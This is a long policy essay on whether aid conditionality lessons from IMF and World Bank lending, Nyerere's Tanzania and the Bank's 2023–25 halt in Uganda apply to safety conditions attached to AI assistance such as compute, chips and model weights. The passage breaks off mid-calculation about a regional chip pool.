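A donor that has justified a condition under paragraph 16 of the Paris Declaration still has to get the recipient to comply. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, have decades of experience with this. Economists have found that recipients mostly did what their own politics favoured, and that lenders often paid them anyway. How far these findings apply to AI assistance depends on the kind of condition.

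In a foreword to Zormelo's *Is Aid Conditionality Consistent with National Sovereignty?*, the economist Tony Killick calls conditionality "an exchange of money for policy action". That description fits the loans of the 1980s and 1990s well. A donor that wants monthly logs from a data centre it paid for is asking for much less.

### Sorting the conditions

A policy condition requires a government to change how it runs the country, for instance by devaluing the currency or selling a state firm. A safeguard limits only what the recipient does with the thing transferred, as when a nuclear supplier requires that a reactor be used only for peaceful purposes. A rule against training large models on donated chips is a safeguard, while a requirement to pass a national law against training them anywhere is a policy condition.

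Lenders have found it easy to move from conditions that protect their money to conditions that require wider reforms. The IMF's founding articles have it lend under "adequate safeguards", which Mohsin Khan of the IMF takes to mean assurance that borrowers will use the money as agreed and repay it (Khan (2001), in *IMF Conditionality and Country Ownership of Programs*). When the Fund was founded, the United States expected to be the main contributor and wanted it to have wide policing powers, while Britain and other likely borrowers resisted. Guidelines from 1979 still limited the Fund's tests mainly to macroeconomic variables and allowed others only in exceptional cases. Yet the average IMF programme had 2 "structural" conditions, such as privatisation or tariff cuts, in 1987 and 14 in 1997–99, according to figures cited by Killick (2004), in *Politics, Evidence and the New Aid Agenda*. Fund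 staff could defend each one as a way of protecting the loan. A donor worried about catastrophic risk could move just as gradually from requiring a country to protect a model's weights to requiring it to rewrite its computer-crime law.

Conditions also differ in when the recipient must meet them. Khan describes prior actions, such as passing a budget or a law, which a government completes before any money arrives. Performance criteria apply while the programme runs. The lender pays in instalments, called tranches, and releases each one if the government has hit its targets by a set date. A floating tranche has no set date, so the lender pays whenever the government completes the reform. Khan also discusses outcomes-based terms, which the Accra signatories called results-based.

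A recipient may propose a condition itself or accept it under pressure. Khan admits that some borrowers are so eager for the first payment that they sign without being convinced, and that these agreements are more likely to break down. But he thinks programmes that governments design for themselves have generally not worked very well, because governments underestimate their own difficulties. Johnson cares less about who drafted a programme than about whether the country was free to choose it.

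Most of the safety conditions that donors might set are safeguards as long as they cover only the donated goods.

| Safety condition | Safeguard or policy condition | When the recipient must meet it | What the donor can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reporting | Safeguard | Throughout | Remaining cloud time, but little if it has shipped chips |
| Controls built into chips | Safeguard | From delivery, through the hardware | Possibly the use of the chip itself |
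| Security of model weights | Safeguard | Before the transfer, then for as long as the weights exist | Only later models |
| Structured access through an API | Safeguard | Throughout | All access |
| Testing before deployment | Safeguard for a donated model, policy condition if it covers every model in the country | Before each release | Access to the donated model, if the donor hosts it |
| Limits on large training runs | Safeguard on donated compute, policy condition if nationwide | Throughout | Remaining cloud time |
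| Joining a treaty or coalition | Policy condition | Signature before payment, observance afterwards | Later instalments |

None of these is outcomes-based, because that approach suits rare disasters poorly. The wording of a condition also does not show whether the recipient wanted it. One government might ask for a reporting rule because it wants to know who is using its machines, while another might accept an identical rule because it needs the chips.

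### What the studies of adjustment lending found

In a 1993 study for the World Bank, Johnson and Wasty examined 81 of the Bank's policy-based loans to 38 countries between 1980 and 1988. According to a former IMF researcher, also named Johnson, they scored ownership on four things: who took the initiative, how far the key policymakers agreed on the problem and the remedy, whether the top leaders backed the programme with early action and public statements, and whether the government built support outside its own ranks. Ownership correlated positively and significantly with the success ratings given by the Bank's evaluation department.

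Johnson and Wasty themselves warned of circular reasoning, where an analyst concludes that a country must have owned a programme because it succeeded. Scoring the parts of ownership separately makes this less likely. But the 1993 study covered loans from 1980 to 1988, so hindsight may have inflated the ownership scores of the successful ones.

Killick's *Principals, Agents and the Failings of Conditionality* (1997) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 21 developing countries, mostly in their dealings with the World Bank. Johnson quotes Killick and his collaborators as finding that in 18 of the 21, ownership or its absence had a decisive influence on how far the government implemented the programme. Their explanation is that officials carry out reforms they believe to be in their own and their compatriots' interests, and that donors' objectives rarely match those interests. In a book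 on the subject, Killick argues that conditionality tends to be coercive, not co-operative as is commonly assumed.

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, statistically analysed a larger set of loans. They started with 272 World Bank adjustment loans that ended between 1980 and 1995, and could relate 220 of them to conditions in the borrowing country. They measured success by a yes-or-no verdict from the Bank's evaluation department, which answers to the Bank's board, not its managers. The evaluators asked whether the reform had happened, since a government could meet trivial conditions without reforming anything. They judged 36 per cent of the programmes to be failures.

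For 182 loans, Dollar and Svensson could also compare what the Bank had done.

| | Successful loans (117) | Failed loans (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff-weeks of preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks of supervision | 69 | 101 |

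Successful and failed loans had almost the same number of conditions. Bank staff spent about 50% more time supervising the failed loans, but staff rush to loans that are in trouble, so the difference doesn't show that supervision causes failure. Dollar and Svensson corrected for this by using factors that affect staff time but don't otherwise affect success, such as the country's region and population, and found no relationship between staff effort and success.

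Domestic politics did predict success. Dollar and Svensson could classify 75 per cent of the loans correctly knowing only whether the government had been elected, how long it had been in power, how many crises it faced and how ethnically divided the country was. In their model, a newly elected government has a 95 per cent chance of carrying out a reform, while an authoritarian leader 13 years into office has about a 65 per cent chance. They recommended selectivity, aid officials' term for choosing recipients who already intend to follow the policies in question.

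The 75 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "success" every time would have been right for 64 per cent of the loans. The finding about the number of conditions is also weaker than later writers tend to assume. Dollar and Svensson dropped that variable before they corrected for the Bank's own behaviour, so if the Bank set more conditions for governments it distrusted, the comparison could hide a real benefit. The corrected estimates for staff time are too imprecise to rule out a fair-sized effect in either direction. Still, if setting many conditions worked well, it is hard to see how the failed loans could have had 44 conditions.

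Conditions on how a country is governed did even worse. Killick cites a 1997 study in which donor pressure produced political change in only two of 29 cases.

### Why lenders paid anyway

In the 1980s the World Bank approved four adjustment loans to Zambia, totalling $212 million. Its evaluators later judged three of them failures, but the Bank had cancelled less than 2 per cent of the money. Dollar and Svensson report that the Bank paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, whether or not the borrower had met the conditions.

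Economists usually explain this by working backwards from the moment when the recipient has broken a condition:

1. The donor now has to pay or withhold, and withholding hurts the donor too. Berlinschi (2014) gives two reasons from the economic literature. A donor that cares about the poor makes them worse off by stopping aid, which economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. A lender may also fear that without new money the government will stop repaying its old debts.
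2. The officials in charge have reasons of their own to pay. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, who wrote that agencies reward staff for the volume of money they move, and that unspent funds may mean a smaller budget the next year. By the time anyone evaluates the programme, most of those responsible have moved to other jobs.
3. The recipient can foresee all this when it signs, so it expects the donor to pay whatever happens. It carries out the reforms it wanted anyway, adds some cheap and visible ones, and delays or reverses the rest.
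4. The donor can foresee it too, but can't fix it by promising to be strict, because it will want to break that promise when the time comes. Svensson, in *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?*, shows that the standard aid contract has this flaw, which economists call time inconsistency.

Svensson also predicts that governments have less reason to reduce poverty if they expect donors to give more to countries with more poor people. In an early test, Svensson found some support for this in the data.

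The IMF stops paying fairly often. According to Khan, only 45 per cent of its programmes between 1977 and 1997 paid out three-quarters of the loan. That seems to contradict the theory, although some of those governments may simply have stopped needing the money. But governments care about what happens afterwards, and Killick concluded that they had learned to expect no more than temporary inconvenience. He cites research that found little association between a country's compliance with the IMF and its later credits. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis likewise observe in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* that countries routinely fail to carry out IMF reforms and frequently return for a new programme.

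Some governments may be unable to comply. The political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg and his co-authors, who studied individual IMF conditions from 1980 to 2009, argue that some programmes may be unimplementable by design. The number of conditions varies widely, and Thomas Stubbs and his co-authors point out that Romania's programme had 126 in 2004 while Morocco's had four in 2013. A stronger threat won't help a ministry that lacks staff, so this explanation calls for a different remedy.

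### A worked example

Suppose a donor offers a government $12 million of cloud computing time. Before the account opens, the government must set up an office to report on how people use the computing time, at a cost of $3 million. If the government skips the office, there is some chance that the donor will notice and cancel the whole grant. The government gains by complying only if that chance is above 25 per cent, because the office costs a quarter of what the grant is worth.

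The World Bank's record suggests a much lower risk of cancellation. At 10 per cent, the government risks an average loss of $1.2 million to save $3 million, so it does not set up the office. It could do better still by paying one official $100,000 to write plausible reports. If the reports cut the risk to 3 per cent, the average loss falls to $360,000 and the total cost is $460,000, which is roughly why governments comply only in part.

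Now suppose the government values the office for its own reasons, perhaps because it suspects that someone is misusing its machines. If it values the office at $2.7 million, real compliance costs it a net $300,000, which is less than the cost of pretending. The donor's threat hasn't changed, but the government's ownership makes it strong enough to bring about real compliance.

The timing of payment can affect compliance as much as ownership does. Suppose the donor provides $1 million of cloud time a month for a year, and the office costs $250,000 a month to run. After each month in which the government doesn't run it, there is a 10 per cent chance that the donor ends the programme. Complying is worthwhile as long as the government expects at least $2.5 million in future benefits, because a tenth of that is $250,000. Working back from the last month, the government complies for nine months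 and stops for the final three, when the remaining benefits are too small to justify the expense. The donor could keep the office open for longer by offering to renew the grant.

If the donor ships $12 million of chips instead, it has nothing left to withhold once the government has installed them. The government will then close the office unless it wants the office anyway or hopes for another shipment.

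### Conditions that did change policy

*The Failure of Aid and Adjustment Policies in Sub-Saharan Africa* uses game theory to model a donor and a recipient that each try to get as much as possible out of the aid and its conditions. The model predicts that recipients will generally break conditions without penalty, unless someone compensates the people who lose from the reform or the reform visibly works. Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana are exceptions that fit this prediction, because compensation and consistent policies on investment and exports made the donors' advice credible there. Fraser and Whitfield's study of a later period counted Ghana among the countries that had not substantially challenged donors' dominance, so a condition can apparently work in a country that has little control over its own policies.

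Compliance may also have improved after the period the early studies covered. Killick, though a critic of conditionality, reports a review of 24 IMF operations in which governments fully implemented 65 per cent of the conditions and ignored only 10 per cent. The World Bank's evaluators rated about 60 per cent of adjustment loans satisfactory in the 1980s and 86 per cent in 1999–2000. But the share of IMF programmes that paid out less than half the agreed money rose from 29 per cent in 1983–87 to 46 per cent in 1993–97. Killick thought the evidence too mixed for a firm judgement.

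The most favourable recent result is in *International monetary fund conditionality and structural reforms* (Apeti and Gomado, 2025), which covered 64 developing countries from 1980 to 2014 and found that IMF conditionality promoted structural reforms. The size of the effect varied with the type of condition, the type of reform, the time frame and how far the country had already reformed. The study used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to the countries outside IMF programmes that most resemble those inside them.

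That method addresses the main difficulty in this literature, which is that countries choose whether to enter a programme. A government that already wants to reform may go to the IMF for money or political cover, and the conditions then appear to have caused its reforms. Entropy balancing can match countries on income or inflation but not on a finance minister's private intentions, so some of the effect that Apeti and Gomado found may come from governments that already wanted to reform. Every country in Dollar and Svensson's data had a loan, so they could not test whether the offer of money leads governments to reform. They thought a conditional loan might help a sincere reformer, who could use the conditions to constrain opponents or successors, much as a government can by joining the World Trade Organization.

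Selection can also make conditions look worse than they are, because countries go to the IMF when they are in trouble. Recent studies try to correct for this with difference-in-differences, which compares how countries change after entering a programme with how others change over the same years. Pan, King and Nosrati (2026), in *The IMF, Structural Adjustment, and Poverty*, use it to study poverty from 1980 to 2019. Boston University's *Adjustment without Accumulation* (2026) uses it to study investment, and reports that countries in IMF programmes invested less, with a gap of more than 36 per cent by the fifth year. The method can't fully correct for selection, because a country whose economy was about to collapse would have invested less in any case. The results for private investment were also less often statistically significant.

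These two studies examine whether programmes made people better off, which is separate from whether governments complied, because a government can comply fully with a harmful condition. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a review of 21 recent academic studies and the IMF's own research, finds that the programmes have a better record on growth than they used to, but also links them to more poverty, inequality, neonatal mortality and deforestation.

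Greece shows that a determined lender can get an unwilling government to accept its terms. In July 2015 Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras, who had won office by promising to end austerity, accepted a third bailout on terms he said he did not believe in, and parliament approved it with 222 of its 300 votes. The European Central Bank had capped its emergency lending to Greek banks, which had closed. The lenders could cut off money within days, and the government had nowhere else to borrow.

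### Which findings carry over to AI

Adjustment conditions failed largely because they left some groups in the country worse off. Johnson cites a study by Ivanova and colleagues which found that powerful vested interests in parliament, political divisions and a weak civil service all undermined IMF programmes. Safety conditions should meet less resistance than cuts in food subsidies did, because a rule about reporting large training runs would hurt hardly anyone in a country where nobody trains large models. But such conditions would also have few supporters, and a weak civil service would be just as much of an obstacle. Parliament could quickly pass a testing law as a prior action, but the ministry might never hire anyone to do the tests. A floating tranche would suit this case better than a deadline, because the donor could release compute as the government hires and trains testers.

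AI assistance differs most from a loan in how the donor can threaten to withhold it. Khan argues that the IMF needs conditions because its borrowers have no collateral that a foreign lender would accept. A donor that provides cloud time never hands over the asset, so it doesn't need collateral. It can also punish more precisely, for example by suspending the account of a research group that starts an unreported training run while leaving the hospitals' software running. Nobody else suffers, so the Samaritan's dilemma hardly arises and the recipient has good reason to believe the threat.

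This works only for safeguards. If the government fails to ratify a treaty, there is no single account to suspend, and the donor would have to cut off the hospitals or back down. Metered access would therefore make limits on compute use easier to enforce, but would help much less with wider policy demands. A donor that has shipped chips or copied weights to the recipient is in much the same position as the World Bank was in Zambia.

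Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list four constraints on donors who set conditions: the weakness of threats, evasion, competition among donors and the cost of monitoring. All four apply to AI assistance to some extent. Evasion often works through fungibility, meaning that aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own resources for another. A university that moves its farming models onto donated compute can use its own chips for whatever the donor forbids. Donors can monitor a cloud account cheaply, but monitoring a distant data centre would cost far more. Competition may be the hardest constraint to overcome, since a government that loses American cloud time may be able to get a Chinese offer or download a free model.

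The donor's politics could also weaken the threat of suspension. Boston University's review found that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans on softer terms. A donor that gives AI assistance to win allies will be reluctant to suspend an ally's account.

According to Svensson's model, tying aid may make donors' threats more credible. Cloud time from a single supplier is almost by definition tied, so safeguards attached to it may be easier to enforce. But since the Paris Declaration, donors have promised to untie aid for the sake of ownership, because tying leaves recipients with less choice.

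Finally, adjustment lending could do some good even with a failure rate of 36 per cent, because each successful reform helped the country that made it. But if ten countries hold copies of a dangerous model's weights and one fails to guard them, the other nine countries' care no longer protects anyone. A donor with the World Bank's record would do better to offer structured access than to share the weights.

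## Paternalism and the older dispute over aid conditions

Governments that objected to aid conditions argued that the lender had no right to set them, an objection that would stand even if every condition worked. They rarely argued that the conditions would fail. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, made the case against the lender's right in a 1980 New Year message to foreign diplomats, more carefully than most who came after him.

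### From Arusha to Nairobi

Tanzania badly needed foreign currency. Its war against Idi Amin's Uganda had cost about $500 million, oil bills were rising sharply and export prices were falling. The IMF was willing to lend, but talks broke off in late 1979, mostly over the Fund's demand for an immediate 10 per cent devaluation, according to Multinational Monitor's *IMF, Tanzania Bury Hatchet* (1980).

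*Nyerere and IMF*, by the Tanzanian bloggers Mwanyoka and Mwambulukutu (2009), reprints a long extract from the message. Nyerere accepted some conditions. He had expected "non-ideological" ones, meant to ensure that nobody wasted the money, built villas with it or moved it into Swiss bank accounts. He also accepted that the IMF could ask how Tanzania planned to solve its problem in the longer term. But he refused terms that decided policy, and asked, "When did the IMF become an International Ministry of Finance?" Tanzania would not devalue merely because that was the standard free-market remedy, give up the import controls that brought in quinine instead of cosmetics, or abandon primary schooling for every child. Spending cuts might be necessary, he said, but "we will decide whether they fall on public services or private expenditure".

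Nyerere distinguished between safeguards and policy conditions in much the same way, but from the recipient's side. In his view, the IMF could protect its money but not run the country.

That July, Tanzania hosted a conference on the monetary system in the town of Arusha, with participants from 13 countries. They produced a text called the Arusha Initiative, which moved the dispute from the terms of loans to who sets them. *Exposing the IMF and World Bank* (Jamal, 1982) is an address by Tanzania's finance minister, who took part and joined the call to revise the whole system set up at Bretton Woods in the 1940s. *The IMF and Africa in the 1980s*, by the economist Helleiner, quotes the participants, who called the IMF "a basically political institution" whose policies had helped to limit democracy. The subtitle of *The Arusha initiative* (1980) calls for a UN conference on money and finance,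 and Jamaica and Tanzania forwarded the text to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 27 August 1980 from the Permanent Representative of Jamaica*, 1980). The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, had already tried to write a fuller critique of the financial system at a UN trade conference, as Griffith-Jones (1980) describes in *International Monetary and Financial Issues for Developing Countries after UNCTAD V*.

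By the time the letter went out, Tanzania had provisionally settled with the IMF. Under a deal of 8 August, it would get $200 million over two years and cut its spending, and the two sides would study devaluation together until April 1981. But according to Multinational Monitor's *IMF "Sabotage" In Tanzania, Says Nyerere* (1981), within a year the IMF had suspended a $221 million loan because Tanzania missed its targets for spending and overdue payments, and Nyerere accused the IMF of "engaging in sabotage". His successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, negotiated a new deal and began to liberalise the economy, as The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1980s* recounts.

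The objection became broader in UN texts. The UN General Assembly's *Nairobi outcome document of the High-level United Nations Conference on South-South Cooperation* (2009) records what governments agreed in Nairobi that December. Paragraph 11 lists "non-conditionality" among the guiding principles, beside national ownership and non-interference in domestic affairs. Under paragraph 18, South-South cooperation is to be "free from any conditionalities". The document makes no exception for theft or waste, which Nyerere had thought a lender could reasonably guard against. The General Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 21 December.

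The same paragraph 18 states that South-South cooperation should not be seen as official development assistance. The principle therefore applies only to cooperation among southern countries and places no duty on northern donors. Even among southern countries, it may protect recipients less than it seems to. In a comment under the 2009 blog post, Mwambulukutu complained that Tanzania would spend much of a new Chinese farming grant on supplies from China. Tied aid is also conditional, though the drafters in Nairobi did not mention it.

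In January 2024 the Group of 77 applied the objection to aid in general. Its *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), agreed by heads of state and government in Kampala, declared that aid should follow recipients' own priorities and "should not be tied to conditionalities" (para. 52). That goes well beyond the Paris Declaration, which only restricts conditions. The group's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) was milder, asking the IMF, the World Bank and bilateral donors to align their programmes with national strategies. These texts are good evidence of what governments want but weaker evidence of what citizens want, since diplomats wrote them.

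### Whether a state can be treated like a child

What Nyerere resented is usually called paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defined it as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. Under his later definition, one party acts paternalistically when it interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes this will make the other better off. The standard example is a law that makes drivers wear seat belts.

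Aid conditions fit this definition badly. A lender that offers money on terms takes nothing away, and the borrower can decline. Nyerere conceded this when he said the choice was "theirs-and ours". But he added that Tanzania had heard a "threatening whisper" that without the IMF's approval it would get no other money. He had some grounds for this, since commercial banks were refusing new loans, and Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, the country's main aid-givers, did not fill the gap. Conditions set by the only lender left come much closer to interference.

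Later critics broadened the definition of paternalism so that it again covers aid. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, Seana Shiffrin (2000) argues that paternalism is centrally a matter of substituting one's own judgement for another person's on something that is properly the other's to control. This doesn't require force, and can even be done by refusing to help. Jonathan Quong (2011), in *Liberalism without Perfection*, emphasises the negative judgement that the other person can't manage his own affairs well. On either account, a donor can be paternalistic just by withholding money until a government makes what the donor considers a more sensible choice.

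All three wrote about people, however, and a state can't be physically injured or have its feelings hurt. The political scientist Michael Barnett has done the most to apply the idea to world politics. *International Paternalism and Humanitarian Governance* (2012) treats paternalism as a mixture of care and control that runs through humanitarian work, and doesn't assume that work is wrong because it is paternalistic. Barnett has also traced a change in the source of the helpers' confidence, from religion and beliefs about civilisation among missionaries and colonial officials to expertise among modern agencies. The IMF of 1980 fits the modern pattern. Helleiner thought it had imposed its programmes with more confidence than later events, or the limits of economics, could justify.

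Outsiders can treat a state paternalistically in a derivative sense. A population makes decisions together through its state, so an outsider who overrides the state "for the country's own good" also overrides its people. The charge of paternalism is therefore only as strong as the link between the state and its people, and it has more force when it comes from an elected government than from a junta.

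Whether a condition is paternalistic also depends on the donor's motive. A donor might supply a diagnostic model only if the health ministry first tests it on local patients. If the purpose is to protect those patients, the condition is paternalistic towards the ministry, though it may be sensible. If the donor instead insists on guarding a model's weights so that thieves can't use them against people elsewhere, the condition is not paternalistic, because it isn't meant for the recipient's good. It needs a justification based on harm to other countries.

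### Five complaints that travel together

People who object to aid conditions usually object to more than paternalism. Nyerere's message contains at least four complaints, and opponents of conditions have long added a fifth, that donors don't follow their own advice. Each complaint depends on different facts, and a donor that answers one may leave the others unanswered.

| Complaint | What would have to be true | If the condition is in fact wise |
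|---|---|---|
| The donor claims to know better | The donor is acting for the recipient's good, and its judgement is no better than the recipient's | The complaint fails on substance, though the donor may still have been insulting |
| The donor has no standing to decide | The decision belongs to the recipient, and no agreement or harm to others gives the donor a say | It survives in full |
| The donor breaks its own rule at home | In comparable circumstances the donor doesn't do what it asks of others | It survives until the donor changes its conduct |
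| The donor serves itself | The donor would drop or alter the condition if it stopped benefiting | It survives as a reason for distrust |
| The donor blames the recipient for harm it caused | The donor helped to cause the problem and leaves the recipient to pay for the cure | It survives as a claim for compensation |

In a dispute over aid conditions, one side rarely knows best about everything. Helleiner was sympathetic to African governments but thought that delaying devaluation had led to smuggling and tighter controls, and that longer delays made the eventual shock bigger. So the IMF may well have been right about Tanzania's exchange rate. But it had only 1,525 professional staff in 1982, few of them living abroad, and until shortly before then had done little work in Africa. It had much less reason to think it understood Tanzania's schools or clinics.

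The complaint about standing doesn't depend on who is right. A doctor with the correct diagnosis still needs the patient's consent to operate. Nyerere accepted that cuts might be needed and insisted only that Tanzanians choose them. To answer this complaint, donors need more than better evidence. They need either the recipient's agreement or an argument that the decision was never the recipient's alone.

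In *Casting the First Stone*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2006) observed that critics can lose the right to condemn something, even if they are right about it, by doing the same thing or helping to bring it about. His two cases match two of the complaints in the table. But a demand is not quite the same as a condemnation, because a government that suffers from bad reporting rules would gain from better ones even if the donor's rules at home were worse.

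The Group of 77 also rejects the obvious remedy for hypocrisy, which is one rule for everybody. In paragraph 24 of the Kampala text, the leaders object to identical obligations "forced on unequal participants". A donor that held a ministry with three engineers to the same reporting standard as a frontier AI company would avoid the charge of hypocrisy but face this objection. The two demands are compatible if duties rise with capacity.

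A donor that acts purely for its own advantage isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the recipient's good, but critics often allege both self-interest and paternalism. Nyerere called the IMF a device by which powerful economic forces in some rich countries increased their power over poor ones. The Tanzanian writer Malima likewise argued in *The IMF and World Bank Conditionality* that the rich countries used the two institutions to control Third World economies. Yet self-interest can also soften terms. Michael Moffitt, one of the organisers of the Arusha conference, thought the IMF had eased off in 1980 because Western governments valued Nyerere's stability and wanted him to stay in power. To show that a condition is self-serving, a critic has to show what the donor would have asked for if it had nothing to gain, which is difficult from outside.

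Nyerere also insisted that most of Tanzania's trouble came from abroad. Helleiner's figures partly support him. In 1982 the prices of African countries' commodity exports, relative to those of their imports, were worse than at any time since independence, or even since the Great Depression. Borrowing had also become more expensive, including from the IMF and the World Bank. But neither institution set the price of coffee, and Malima admitted that some of Tanzania's farming problems had domestic causes. Helleiner also noticed that governments often welcomed the chance to blame the IMF for cuts they would have had to make anyway. Where outsiders did cause part of the damage, they should pay for more of the proposed remedy, but it doesn't follow that the remedy is wrong.

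### What defenders of conditions reply

Defenders of conditions share Buiter's doubt that a government speaks for all its people. They argue that a condition may protect people from their rulers, and that the rulers are the ones complaining about it. Nyerere's own list supports this, because a rule against officials banking public money in Switzerland protects taxpayers from officials. This argument is strongest where the people affected have asked for help and the penalty falls on the rulers. It is much weaker if the donor only assumes that people want its protection, or if stopping the money closes their clinics. It also assumes that the rulers and the people disagree. When a majority supports the policy the donor objects to, the donor is protecting a minority from its fellow citizens, and it has to appeal to that minority's rights because it can't claim to speak for the people.

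They also reply that a donor may choose what it pays for. Nobody is owed a particular grant, and a donor that won't fund segregated schools is refusing to take part, which is different from governing the country. This argument is convincing for safeguards but less so for policy conditions, because a donor that withholds a road to change a criminal law is using the road to pressure the government.

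The reply also assumes that other donors will make up their own minds. Helleiner expected bilateral aid to depend increasingly on whether a country had reached agreement with the IMF, since donor governments often lacked the expertise to judge for themselves. If donors defer to the IMF, its refusal decides the matter for all of them. Borrowing countries are also members of the IMF and the World Bank, which is why Nyerere wanted the IMF to become an instrument of all its members. A member can reasonably object to the terms of a common fund in a way that the recipient of a gift can't.

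### The World Bank and Uganda

Events in Uganda between 2023 and 2025 tested both sides of this argument. In May 2023 President Yoweri Museveni signed the Anti-Homosexuality Act, which imposed life imprisonment for same-sex acts and allowed the death penalty for "aggravated homosexuality". In June some 170 civil society groups urged the World Bank to respond, and on 8 August it announced that the Act "fundamentally contradicts" its values. The Bank said it would not put new public lending for Uganda before its board until it had tested extra measures to protect sexual and gender minorities from discrimination in the projects it financed. Existing projects continued.

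Ugandan officials made several of the five complaints within days. Museveni accused the Bank of using money to coerce Ugandans into giving up their faith, culture and sovereignty, a complaint about standing. Okello Oryem, a junior foreign minister, asked why the Bank had picked on Uganda when some Middle Eastern states executed gay people and some American states restricted them. Five months later, when Uganda took over the chair of the Group of 77, Museveni called on development banks to support national priorities without conditions "that infringe on these Countries' sovereignty", and wanted human rights handled objectively and "not politicized" (*Address by H.E. Yoweri Kaguta Museveni, President of the Republic of Uganda*, 2024). His wording leaves room for conditions that don't infringe sovereignty, unlike the summit's blanket rejection.

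Oryem had a point about consistency, because more than sixty countries criminalised same-sex acts in 2023 and the Bank kept lending to many of them. The complaint about standing also has some legal support, because the Bank's founding articles bar it from interfering in a member's political affairs and require it to decide on economic grounds alone. The Bank could answer that a health or education project is worse if it frightens away some of its intended users. That argument justifies protections inside projects, but it would hardly justify a demand to repeal the Act, and the Bank did not demand repeal in its announcement.

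"Paternalism" poorly describes what the Bank did. The Bank wasn't trying to improve the Ugandan government's welfare, and the people it meant to protect were in danger from that government. Self-interest is also hard to find, unless one counts the Bank's wish to satisfy its Western shareholders.

The argument that conditions protect people from their rulers is weaker here than one might expect. All but two of the 389 members of parliament present had voted for the bill in March, and there is little sign that most Ugandans disagreed with them. So the Bank was defending a minority against an elected majority. The minority's own advocates had long been wary of this kind of help. In 2011, when Britain threatened to cut aid over gay rights, dozens of African organisations signed a public statement warning that donor sanctions reinforced unequal power and could provoke a backlash against the people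 they were supposed to help. These activists wanted the laws repealed, but they also raised the complaint about harm the donor caused, pointing out that Britain had written many of the laws during colonial rule.

In 2014, after Uganda passed an earlier version of the law, a coalition of Ugandan activists, the Civil Society Coalition on Human Rights and Constitutional Law, opposed general aid cuts because ordinary people would suffer for their government's choices, but supported cutting money to departments that took part in persecution. By that standard the Bank's later halt was too broad, because it stopped all new loans, including those for schools. The Bank had also postponed a $90 million health loan in 2014 over the earlier law. A Ugandan court struck that law down some months later, but it did so because parliament had passed the law without a quorum, so the case is little evidence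 of whether withholding the loan worked.

In April 2024 the Constitutional Court removed some provisions of the 2023 Act, including a duty to report suspected offences, and upheld the rest. In June 2025, with the Act still in force, the Bank announced that it was satisfied with the protective measures in its existing projects and that its board had approved three new projects, in education, social protection and help for refugees. It said it could not carry out its mission unless everyone could take part in the projects it finances.

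That outcome fits the record of adjustment lending, in which governments mostly kept the policies they wanted. If the measures work, the halt may still have gained some protection for gay Ugandans within the Bank's projects. The measures depend partly on people reporting discrimination, and a gay Ugandan who reports it risks exposure under a law that carries a life sentence, so a low number of complaints would not be evidence of success. The government could accept the measures because they left the law alone, and for the same reason they do nothing for gay Ugandans outside those projects.

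## Whether protecting other countries justifies a condition

In Uganda the World Bank tried to protect people from their own government. Donors who want safety conditions on AI assistance usually claim to protect people in other countries, which is a stronger justification. A rule that keeps thieves from using a government's computers against its neighbours isn't paternalistic on its face, because it isn't meant for that government's own good. Even someone who thinks the IMF had no right to set Tanzania's exchange rate can accept that a country shouldn't endanger its neighbours.

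A donor who defends a condition this way needs four premises:

1. This assistance raises the risk of grave harm in other countries.
2. The condition would lower that risk.
3. No less intrusive step would lower it as much.
4. The donor has the right to set the condition.

All four have to be true of the particular assistance and condition. A general belief that AI is dangerous doesn't establish any of them.

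### Whether the assistance adds to the risk

The best reason to think that protecting other countries can justify a condition is the precautionary one, that wider access means more misuse. Dennis and colleagues add that it is harder to keep security standards uniform across a more varied group of developers. Neither reason assumes that poorer countries are less responsible than rich ones, since twenty data centres will have more weak passwords than ten wherever they are.

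However, people disagree widely about the size of the risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier prediction contests, put it at 0.38 per cent. Governments disagree too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the European Union has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. An American donor would have trouble explaining a condition meant to guard against a risk that its own president has called a hoax.

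These estimates also cover AI as a whole, while a donor needs to know how much risk one grant adds. Nobody can calculate that precisely, but a donor can often explain how the harm would happen. If the donor can't describe a plausible route from the assistance to a disaster abroad, the premise fails, whatever the risk from AI in general. The answer is different in each of the following three examples.

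Suppose a donor pays for a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy by text message. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends such low-cost tools, which it calls "small AI", because they work on basic phones. A wrong answer about bleeding could kill a woman, but she would be in the partner country, whose own ministry chose the chatbot and is responsible for her care. Someone might also try to get help with a biological weapon from the general-purpose model behind the chatbot. But the chatbot gives that person nothing that the developer's ordinary app doesn't, and the developer can restrict it to questions about pregnancy.

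So the assistance adds almost nothing to the risk abroad. There is still good reason to test the chatbot first, because the World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. But testing would protect the country's own patients, so a donor can't justify requiring it by pointing to harm abroad.

**A regional pool of 2,000 AI chips.** Suppose several donors buy the chips for universities and start-ups in neighbouring countries to share, and one team gets the whole pool for 90 days. The size of the largest model it could train depends on how many operations the chips can perform in that time:

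- Each chip performs about 4×10^14 operations a second, so 2,000 chips perform 8×10^17.
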